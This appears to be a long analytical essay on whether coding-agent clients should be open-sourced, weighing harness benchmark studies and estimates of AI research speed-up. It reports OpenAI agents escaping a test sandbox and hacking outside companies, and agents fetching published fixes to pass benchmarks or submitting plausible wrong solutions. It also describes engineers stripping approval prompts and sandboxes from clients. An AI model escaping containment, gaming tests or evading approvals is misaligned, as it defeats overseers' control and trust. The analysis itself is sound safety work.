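Better tools could still help safety if they sped up alignment research more than capabilities research. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers intend. According to the cyborg post, it mostly involves reading, writing, thinking and persuading people, while capabilities research consists of writing code and running experiments on many processors. The writer concluded that open reading and writing tools would favour alignment research. By the same reasoning, coding tools favour capabilities research.

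Suppose programming takes 60% of the time in a capabilities project and 30% in an alignment project. A tool that halves programming time would shorten the capabilities project by 30% and the alignment project by 15%. By the standard of differential progress, the larger gain for capabilities would count against the tool, even though it also speeds up alignment work.

The post has little evidence for this division of labour. It cites two AI researchers who said on a podcast that their work is very empirical. By the post's own account, some alignment work resembles general AI research. One example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. The post also dates from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when there was less to learn from experiments on models than there is now.

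Developments at Anthropic suggest that the gap has narrowed. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several senior capabilities leads. Anthropic probably would not have done this if their skills were of little use in safety work. Some of these jobs are in ordinary security engineering, so the transfers are weaker evidence about alignment research itself. Still, the claim that capabilities work involves more code than safety work is probably truer of independent researchers who write about alignment than of safety teams inside AI companies.

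### Guards that anyone can remove

An open licence also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that supporters of release hope to improve. Someone could delete an open client's list of forbidden commands, switch off its sandbox and remove the code that records what the agent did.

The person most likely to remove an assistant's safety checks may be an AI engineer in a hurry. Suppose the engineer wants a hundred agents to run experiments overnight, but approval prompts keep stopping them. With the source code, the engineer can delete the prompts in a few minutes. If the engineer then shares the modified client, other people may use it without realising the prompts are gone. Removing a check can make an agent faster as well as less safe, so the loss of safeguards is also relevant to the argument about speed.

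A closed client offers only limited protection against this, because a programmer can write a simple harness without guards, and some clients have official modes that skip approvals. A provider would also be unwise to rely on either kind of client to report misuse, since people can edit an open client to send false reports and can tamper with a closed one too.

The commenter who could not imagine a front end needing guards argued that if GPT-3, the model Copilot was then based on, could have done serious harm, it would have done so already. People had given it access to the internet, to computers that would run its code and to gullible humans.

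That made sense for the product at the time. Hackaday's *GitHub Copilot and the Unfulfilled Promises of an Artificial Intelligence Future* (2021) describes an early extension that only offered suggestions. A bad suggestion did nothing until the programmer accepted it and ran the program, so a sandbox around the extension would have had almost nothing to contain.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, Axios reports. Coding clients now run commands, sometimes without asking the user first, so a model that meant to do harm would no longer need to persuade a programmer to run its code.

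The commenter had considered something like this, and asked whether the worry was that a more powerful model would reach computers or gullible people through the extension. The commenter doubted that AI researchers would keep such a model out of risky situations before it got that far. Later events support this part of the objection better than the rest. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and no guard in a customer's code editor would have stopped them. Clients need guards now, but better ones would protect against only some of the ways a model could cause harm.

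### The 2026 calls to pace AI research

By 2026, many people who build AI shared the concern about speed. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies warned in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that automated AI research might advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the tools were for slowing development if it ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

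The signatories were a small share of the companies' staff but included many senior people. According to one count, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and the creator of Claude Code. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), state lawmakers responsible for three AI safety laws also urged the companies to pace development together.

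The employees' letter doesn't mention client code, coding tools or open source, so the signature of Claude Code's creator is no evidence of that person's view on publishing it. OpenAI's endorsement mentions open source only where OpenAI says it hopes to develop pacing tools with other labs and "the open-source community".

Amodei went further than the letter in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. None of these is a rule about publishing client code. Amodei wants AI research to slow down, and Anthropic keeps Claude Code closed, but neither fact shows that he opposes release.

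Anthropic also set itself a small speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly inadequate and likens it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving in fog near the Grand Canyon. Other critics doubt the premise that AI could soon start improving itself, as the title of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* indicates.

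The waiting period limits what researchers may do with a powerful new model, whereas keeping a client's source closed only stops outsiders from learning how one tool works. The waiting period is therefore a much more direct way to slow AI research, but it would hurt a company more. Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial" in such a close race, while a company may lose little by not publishing its client. Some companies would keep the code closed for commercial reasons anyway.

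Keeping the code closed also lets its maker restrict who uses it later. The commenter who saw no need for guards thought that tools for building complicated software increase the danger unless someone finds a practical way to stop AI labs from using them, and that there probably wasn't one. The maker of a closed service can at least refuse an account, or withhold a new model from its own researchers for two weeks. But a company cannot recall code it has published, and an open licence lets AI companies use that code like anyone else. If governments later restricted the use of coding agents in AI research, the maker of an open client could not stop people from running it with an open-weight model. Most of that difficulty would come from the published model, however, since the client can do little without one.

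## How much the client adds to what the model can do

A client's code may not be worth having, though the arguments for and against release both assume it is. The ability to program may lie in the model, with the client doing little more than passing messages to it and carrying out its requests. A rival would then learn almost nothing useful from reading Codex's code, and the argument against release would fail. The argument for release would be weakened less, because a client's safeguards can be worth improving even if the client adds nothing to the model's ability.

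Researchers can test how much the client adds by giving one model the same tasks in several harnesses. If ability lies in the model, the score should hardly change. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, mostly on SWE-bench or one of its successors. Each SWE-bench task is a real problem reported in an open-source project. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and succeeds if its edited code passes hidden tests.

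### Why a repeated run is the right control

Language models choose their output partly at random, so an agent may solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment that ran each setup ten times, without changes, on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 tasks. Each setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points.

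If a model scores 72% in one harness and 76% in another, the four-point gap could be due to chance, because a second run in the first harness might also have scored 76%. To interpret the gap, a researcher has to rerun the same model in the same harness on the same tasks and see how much the score varies.

Liu and Han ran the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks in three harnesses, and the scores were within 0.2 points of one another. When they repeated the experiment, one harness scored 3.4 points below another, a statistically significant difference that a researcher with only the second run would have reported as a harness effect. Over both runs combined, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

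### Seven models in three harnesses

The three harnesses were Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal Mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code and OpenCode add file tools, long instructions and automatic summaries of long conversations. If these additions made models more capable, Mini-SWE-agent should have come last.

Liu and Han cut the agents off from the internet because, in early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix from GitHub. They ran all seven models on the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators judged to need more than an hour of work. Each number in the table comes from one complete run.

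| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

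The result ranges from about 10 tasks to 38 depending on the model. Changing the harness moves it by two to seven tasks, and two runs of the same model and harness can differ by three. Averaged over the seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

Four of the models also attempted the easier tasks. There are more of these tasks, so the estimate is more precise. Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than Mini-SWE-agent on average, with a 90% interval from -0.9 to 1.2 points. These two harnesses send the most and the least text with every request, so they are about as different as commonly used harnesses get.

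Liu and Han also counted how many of the hard tasks changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, between two runs. A rerun changed 13% of outcomes at the median. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. The choice of which files to edit also depended more on the model than on the harness.

There were exceptions. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode beat Mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. With Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, OpenCode trailed both of the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points. Liu and Han traced much of that deficit to the limit on the length of a single response. When a response hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With a higher limit, OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts at the affected tasks, up from 86, although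 this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

A developer who read in Claude Code's source how it handles a cut-off response could add the same step to OpenCode in an afternoon. But Liu and Han found the problem by examining failed attempts, without needing that source.

The researchers also changed Claude Code itself. They separately removed its file-editing tools, removed its command line, and went back to a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks, so a year of work on the client made no visible difference to this model on this test. But with 45 tasks, the researchers would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445, they could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points, so smaller effects on a single model remain possible.

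### Shares of the variance

Another weakness of SWE-bench Verified is that its tasks are old, so models may have seen the fixes in training. A model that remembers a fix needs little help from its harness, so memorisation would hide differences between harnesses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used a harder and newer benchmark, although they could not rule out memorisation either. They reviewed its 731 public tasks, repaired or removed 480 of them, and kept 642. They then ran three open-weight models in three harnesses, which they call scaffolds.

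| Share of tasks solved | Mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Dan and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in success and failure each factor explained. The task explained 32%, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Particular pairings of model and scaffold explained another 0.4%, and the remaining 65% was variation between attempts at the same task.

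In percentage points, the model makes about three times as much difference as the scaffold. The models range from 88.5% to 97.1% when averaged over the scaffolds, and the scaffolds range from 92.2% to 95.2% when averaged over the models. These figures show a ratio of nine to one because variance squares the differences.

These figures also depend on which models were compared. All three are strong, and two solve nearly everything, so the choice of model could make little difference. Including a weak model would have made the model's share much larger. The 0.3% and 2.7% therefore describe only these nine combinations.

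Inkling, the weakest of the three models, depended most on its harness, with a spread of 7.5 points, compared with 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 0.9 for GLM-5.3. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that solves 97% of tasks in one harness can't do much better in another. But it also fits Liu and Han's results on the easier tasks, where the two weakest models showed the largest differences. If strong models generally need less help, a published client adds less to the models that people worry about most than to weaker ones.

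*Agents' Last Exam*, a broader benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, gives a similar ratio in points. Scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the same harness, though these results come mostly from single runs.

### A smaller comparison and 35 releases of one client

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. They tested each harness with two models. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks depending on the harness, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. They ran each combination of harness, model and task only once, for a total of 300 attempts, so even the eight-point gap could be mostly noise.

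The harnesses differed more in how they failed. When Goose got stuck, it usually stopped without claiming success. OpenHands more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. This pattern appeared with both models. It matters for supervision because people have to check an agent's work more carefully if it tends to submit wrong answers.

If outsiders' contributions make clients much more capable, later releases of an open client should perform better than earlier ones. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source client based on Gemini CLI. They ran each release twice with the same Qwen model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for 3,500 attempts in total.

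Releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with a range of 23% to 39%. Scores showed no significant upward trend (p = 0.23), and one of the earliest releases had the best score. The number of tokens (the small pieces of text in which models read and write) per task rose by over 70%. One version, released a day after the previous one, used 52% more tokens to solve the same share of tasks. Every change had passed the project's automated checks, which did not test how well the agent worked.

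This is fairly strong evidence that a busy open project does not steadily make its agent more capable, but weaker evidence about what such work adds for new models. Developers often change a client to suit the latest model, and the researchers would have missed that benefit because they held an older model fixed.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also sorted the changes by the part of the harness they affected. Changes to the model connection and context handling were most often associated with worse results, while changes to security components were consistently harmless or neutral. Outsiders can therefore probably work on security components without making the agent worse at its tasks or much better.

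### The ARC-AGI-3 result

The most striking evidence on the other side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Models score higher when they need fewer actions compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, and 38.3% after two changes, with a sixth as many output tokens. Bonamy and Choi cite this result in their post about the open Codex harness to show that harness design can matter a great deal.

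The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used compaction, which condenses a long conversation into a shorter one.

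Scores on public games are weak evidence by themselves. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, does not accept them as a measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to those games. But ARC Prize later found a similar effect on unpublished games. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score rose from 62.7% in the standard harness to 99.9% in a second harness that preserves reasoning and uses compaction. At the lowest reasoning setting above none, the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. On games it solved in both harnesses, the model used about half as many tokens in the second.

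So a harness can make an enormous difference. The question of release also depends on which part of the improvement comes from the client's code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles both features.

| Feature | What the client does | What OpenAI's server does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retained reasoning | Stores an encrypted copy of the reasoning and returns it with the next request | Decrypts the reasoning and gives it to the model |
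| Compaction | Notices that the conversation is too long and asks for a shorter version | Condenses the conversation and returns it, partly in encrypted form |

The client has to cooperate, but it does very little of the work and cannot read the reasoning it stores. An early version of the Codex client did more, because it contained the instructions for writing a summary and sent them to the model. Now the server does the condensing. OpenAI documents this feature publicly, and any developer can switch it on by adding one parameter with a length threshold to a request.

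According to OpenAI, its models are trained to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which the official harness was removing. The increase from 13.3% to 38.3% therefore came from a documented service and from training, and a rival would get neither by reading the Codex source. The result shows that harnesses can matter, but it gives little reason to keep a client's code secret.

Comparisons on short tasks may understate what a good client adds to long ones. Most SWE-bench tasks ask for one repair, and an agent can often finish before it fills the model's context window. A research project that lasts for days depends much more on how the client manages context. Liu and Han saw a small example of this with Qwen3.8-27B, when 11 of Mini-SWE-agent's 45 attempts in one run ended because the conversation no longer fit. The other clients failed most of the same tasks too. Liu and Han also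 cite an experiment in which better context handling nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could take only 20,000 tokens at a time.

### Spreads above 20 points

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) reports much larger differences on ordinary programming tasks. It tests seven general-purpose harnesses with three models on 350 tasks. It averages three runs of every combination, so chance cannot explain the largest gaps.

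| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread in points | Spread without GenericAgent and its offshoot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 62.8% | 24.3 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 81.7% | 10.2 | 5.6 |

One harness, GenericAgent, accounts for much of the spread. It is a frugal design that came last with every model but cost between about a fifth and two-fifths as much to run as the top scorer. The last column leaves out GenericAgent and a modified version of it, which shrinks the spreads by about half. Hermes came first with all three models, which would be unlikely if the harness had no effect. These are general-purpose harnesses, and they may differ more in how well they suit programming than the products that Liu and Han compared do.

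Large differences in score can also come from the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues tested this with one harness, OpenClaw, and one model, GLM 5.1. With a bare adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text listing of the exact lines to add and remove. The benchmark could not apply 69% of these patches, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break, and the score was 19.3%. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly, the benchmark software generated the patch from those edits, and the score rose to 71.2%.

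Neither the model nor the harness had changed, so a careless researcher could have blamed OpenClaw for the loss of 52 points. All seven harnesses used the full adapter in the main comparison, so failed patches don't explain the 24.3-point difference. But when researchers compare harnesses without a common method, some of the difference may reflect how carefully they connected each one.

The adapter experiment also helps explain why the client's effect is sometimes large and sometimes small. A model does very badly without a reliable way to edit files, run commands and remember what it has done. Once it has one, further engineering usually adds little to its score. Even Mini-SWE-agent provides this, so a maker that publishes a much larger client is mostly giving away refinements.

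Leaderboard scores for the same model also vary widely between clients. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) lists nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The scores range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode, a gap far larger than the stated error of about three points or less for each entry. Gorinova and colleagues, who work for a company that makes tools for coding agents, argue that such gaps are as large as those between generations of models.

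However, the companies behind these entries chose their own settings. One may have let the model think longer before each action, which can raise the score without any better harness code. Still, Claude Code, the model maker's own client, came last of the nine, so the other companies evidently did not need to copy it to score higher.

### Cost as a form of capability

Two agents that solve the same share of tasks may not be equally useful. If one uses half as many tokens, its owner can run twice as many copies for the same money, or let each copy try twice. Lower cost is therefore a form of capability for anyone with a fixed budget, and the harness affects cost much more than it affects scores.

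In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in Mini-SWE-agent. With 100 million tokens, it would solve about 77 tasks in Pi or 38 in Mini-SWE-agent, although its success rates in the two were only 1.5 points apart. The difference between harnesses depended on the model, since GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task in all three.

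Vats and Golev found the widest gap. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the two programs count tokens. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of cost, since agents resend the conversation at every step and providers charge much less for text the server has recently processed.

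Liu and Han allowed for this by using each provider's prices. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. They attributed the difference to the fixed text that a harness sends with every request, the amount of history it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. The fixed text is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in Mini-SWE-agent. Yet the harness with the shortest fixed text was not always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens.

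With Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, the gap nearly disappeared. An attempt cost 42 cents in Claude Code and 39 cents in each of the other two. If other leading models behave similarly, an AI company would save far less by improving its harness than the factors of 3 and 40 suggest. An independent safety researcher who relies on cheap open-weight models may gain more from a better harness.

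It is also unclear how much of the saving depends on the source being public. Liu and Han measured Claude Code's fixed text and token use even though its source is closed. A competitor can take the same measurements and use them to cut its own costs. Qwen Code's token use rose by over 70% while its source was public, so openness alone did not make the client efficient.

### Harnesses as training environments

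All these comparisons hold the model fixed, so they leave out one way a harness could make models more capable. Developers can train a model inside a harness by giving the model thousands of programming tasks, using tests to decide which attempts succeeded, and adjusting its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. In the process, the model gets used to that harness's tools, such as the exact form of its file-editing command.

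*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, instead of relying on the harness to manage these tasks. Developers may then use records of past attempts to improve the model and harness together. A published harness could contribute to this process even if it doesn't raise an existing model's score.

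Some of what a model learns this way is specific to the harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records of work in one harness lost up to 29 points in a different one. The same models without this extra training varied far less between harnesses. A company that wants its model to work well in Codex may therefore benefit from training it in Codex.

The large commercial models in Liu and Han's experiment showed no such dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in other harnesses on the hard tasks. On the easier tasks it scored about two points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own command-line harness, about the same as in the other three. Perhaps the developers trained these models in many harnesses, or larger models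 adapt more easily.

Developers can train a model in a client without the client's source code. Liu and Han ran six models from other companies in Claude Code, through a layer that translates between the model and the client. Someone could collect training records in the same way, if the licence permits it. Open source mainly makes this easier, because a developer can remove the user interface, run thousands of copies at once and change any tool that slows training down.

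Access to the code matters more when the developer wants to improve the harness automatically, because this requires editing the code. Zheng and colleagues used a method called Meta-Harness, in which a model repeatedly proposes changes to a harness's code and learns from the results. They applied it to GenericAgent, partly because they could modify all of its code. Its scores rose by 2.8 to 6.6 points, depending on the model. But they used the same tasks to develop the changes and to measure the gain, so the improvement on new tasks may be smaller.

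Safety researchers could also use an open client for training. For example, they could train an open-weight model in a real coding harness and penalise every attempt to get around an approval prompt. None of these groups tried this. If someone does, the 29-point loss is a good reason to also test the model in a second harness, because caution learned in one client may not carry over to another.

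## How far coding tools speed up AI research and safety research

A better client can bring dangerous AI closer only if coding tools speed up AI research. Most of the evidence concerns the model and client together. The results range from a slowdown to an eightfold gain, largely because people have measured different things, such as how long a task takes, how much code an engineer produces or how fast AI models improve.

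### Trials with and without AI

The cleanest way to test whether a tool saves time is to randomize when people may use it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI on 246 tasks done by 16 developers. The tasks came from mature open-source projects on which the developers had worked for five years on average. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

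The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

That 19% is not a sound basis for judging the tools of late 2026, because the trial covered tools from February to June 2025. The developers' misjudgment of the effect, by about 40 percentage points, is more relevant today because much of the later evidence consists of people estimating their own speed-up.

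METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, again with AI allowed or forbidden at random. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and the new developers' time by 4% (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

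Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the study. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

A trial that leaves out a few tasks can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes twenty hours without it and two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

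Time had also become harder to measure, because developers who ran several agents at once couldn't easily say how long any one task took. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR has considered shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it might discourage even more of the developers who rely on AI most from taking part.

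### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, about the speed and value of their work. A survey lets people keep using AI, but they have to guess what they would have achieved without it.

Suppose a researcher uses an agent to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days. The task goes many times faster, but the project gains very little if the researcher would never have spent two days on a dashboard. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

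Even the lower figures may be too high. Looking back, respondents estimated the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial found a slowdown at about that time in a different group of programmers. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

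The respondents may also be unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. But the gap between speed and value comes from comparing the same people's answers, so it probably depends less on who chose to respond.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains the best-known company figure. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code into the company's codebase per day as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

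The share of code that AI writes is an even less direct measure of speedup. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that the share depends heavily on which code is counted, and that a figure of 90% would be less impressive than it sounds.

Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have pursued anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees reported a 50% productivity gain. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of another staff survey in its February risk report, citing the survey's small sample, framing and lack of detail.

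The time AI saves on a task can overstate its value if nobody would otherwise have done the task. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic cites this as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the company would not have spent those four years of labour.

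OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the available computing power had grown too.

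These agents still needed a lot of help. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI concluded that agents were meaningfully speeding up research, but that research as a whole would probably not keep pace with the growth in code and experiments.

### From faster coding to faster research

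Suppose coding takes a fraction f of a research project's time, and a tool makes coding k times as fast. The rest of the project takes as long as before, so the whole project runs faster by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If coding takes 40% of research time and becomes twice as fast, research runs 1.25 times as fast. Such a doubling resembles the effect of a whole coding tool, including its model and client. If a better client makes coding only 5% faster, research runs about 1.02 times as fast, and a year-long project finishes a week early. The 5% is an assumption and may be too high, because the harness changed success rates little in most of Liu and Han's comparisons. Even if coding took no time, research could run only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would remain.

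The formula assumes that a project always needs the same mix of code and other work, but researchers may use more code when it becomes easier to produce. For example, a researcher who used to think carefully about which of five experiments to run might now program all five. The extra code then replaces some of the thinking, and the formula underestimates the gain.

Kwa (2026), writing for METR, tried to estimate how much the eightfold rise in code had sped up Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with anything else. The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily extra code can replace other research work. At an elasticity of zero, it can't replace any, and Kwa's model becomes the formula above.

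If code can't replace any other research work, and researchers spend half their time coding, code output could at most double. Even if coding took no time, a researcher would have only twice as much time for everything else, and would need only twice as much code to go with it. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either researchers are using code in place of other work, or much of the new code is unnecessary.

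Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on the elasticity once the eightfold rise is known:

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will shift time from coding to other work, so coding must have become enormously faster for output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their day producing it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same rise. The two effects nearly cancel out. This is partly a coincidence, because eightfold is close to e² (about 7.4), the increase at which they cancel best.

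The estimate depends much more on how useful the new code is. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines as before for the same work, Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. Programmers may also produce a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand. After allowing for such problems, Kwa's central guess is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree.

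The speed-up also depends on the share of their time that researchers are assumed to spend coding. At an elasticity of 1, the speed-up is 8 to the power of that share. If researchers spend 40% of their time coding instead of 50%, it falls from 2.8 to 2.3, and at 30% it falls to 1.9, before any correction for wordy or useless code.

### Does computing power set the pace?

AI progress depends on computing power as well as labour, because testing a new idea can occupy thousands of expensive chips for days. A researcher who works 2.5 times as fast therefore doesn't necessarily make AI improve 2.5 times as fast.

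Economists often describe this with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which progress is proportional to labour to the power a multiplied by computing power to the power 1 − a. The smaller a is, the more computing power matters. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Kwa cites, suggests that a is roughly 0.55. At that value, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress without more computing power.

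In the spring of 2026, by contrast, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast. It finds that implausible, guesses that 5 times as fast would be enough, and reads a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project as implying about 8 times.

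Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research labour has sped up 4 to 9 times. Models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If faster research has doubled the overall pace of improvement, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before, since growth in training computing power hasn't doubled. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

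The table shows what each estimate would mean for the client that makes research labour 2% faster. The last two columns assume that a simple power law connects labour to progress.

| Estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Implied a | Gain in progress from 2% faster labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, according to Redwood Research | about 40 | 0.19 | 0.4% |
| AI Futures Project, according to Redwood Research | about 8 | 0.33 | 0.6% |
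| Cotra | 4 to 9 | 0.32 to 0.5 | 0.6% to 1% |
| Redwood Research | about 5 | 0.43 | 0.8% |
| Greenblatt, according to Kwa | about 3.5 | 0.55 | 1.1% |

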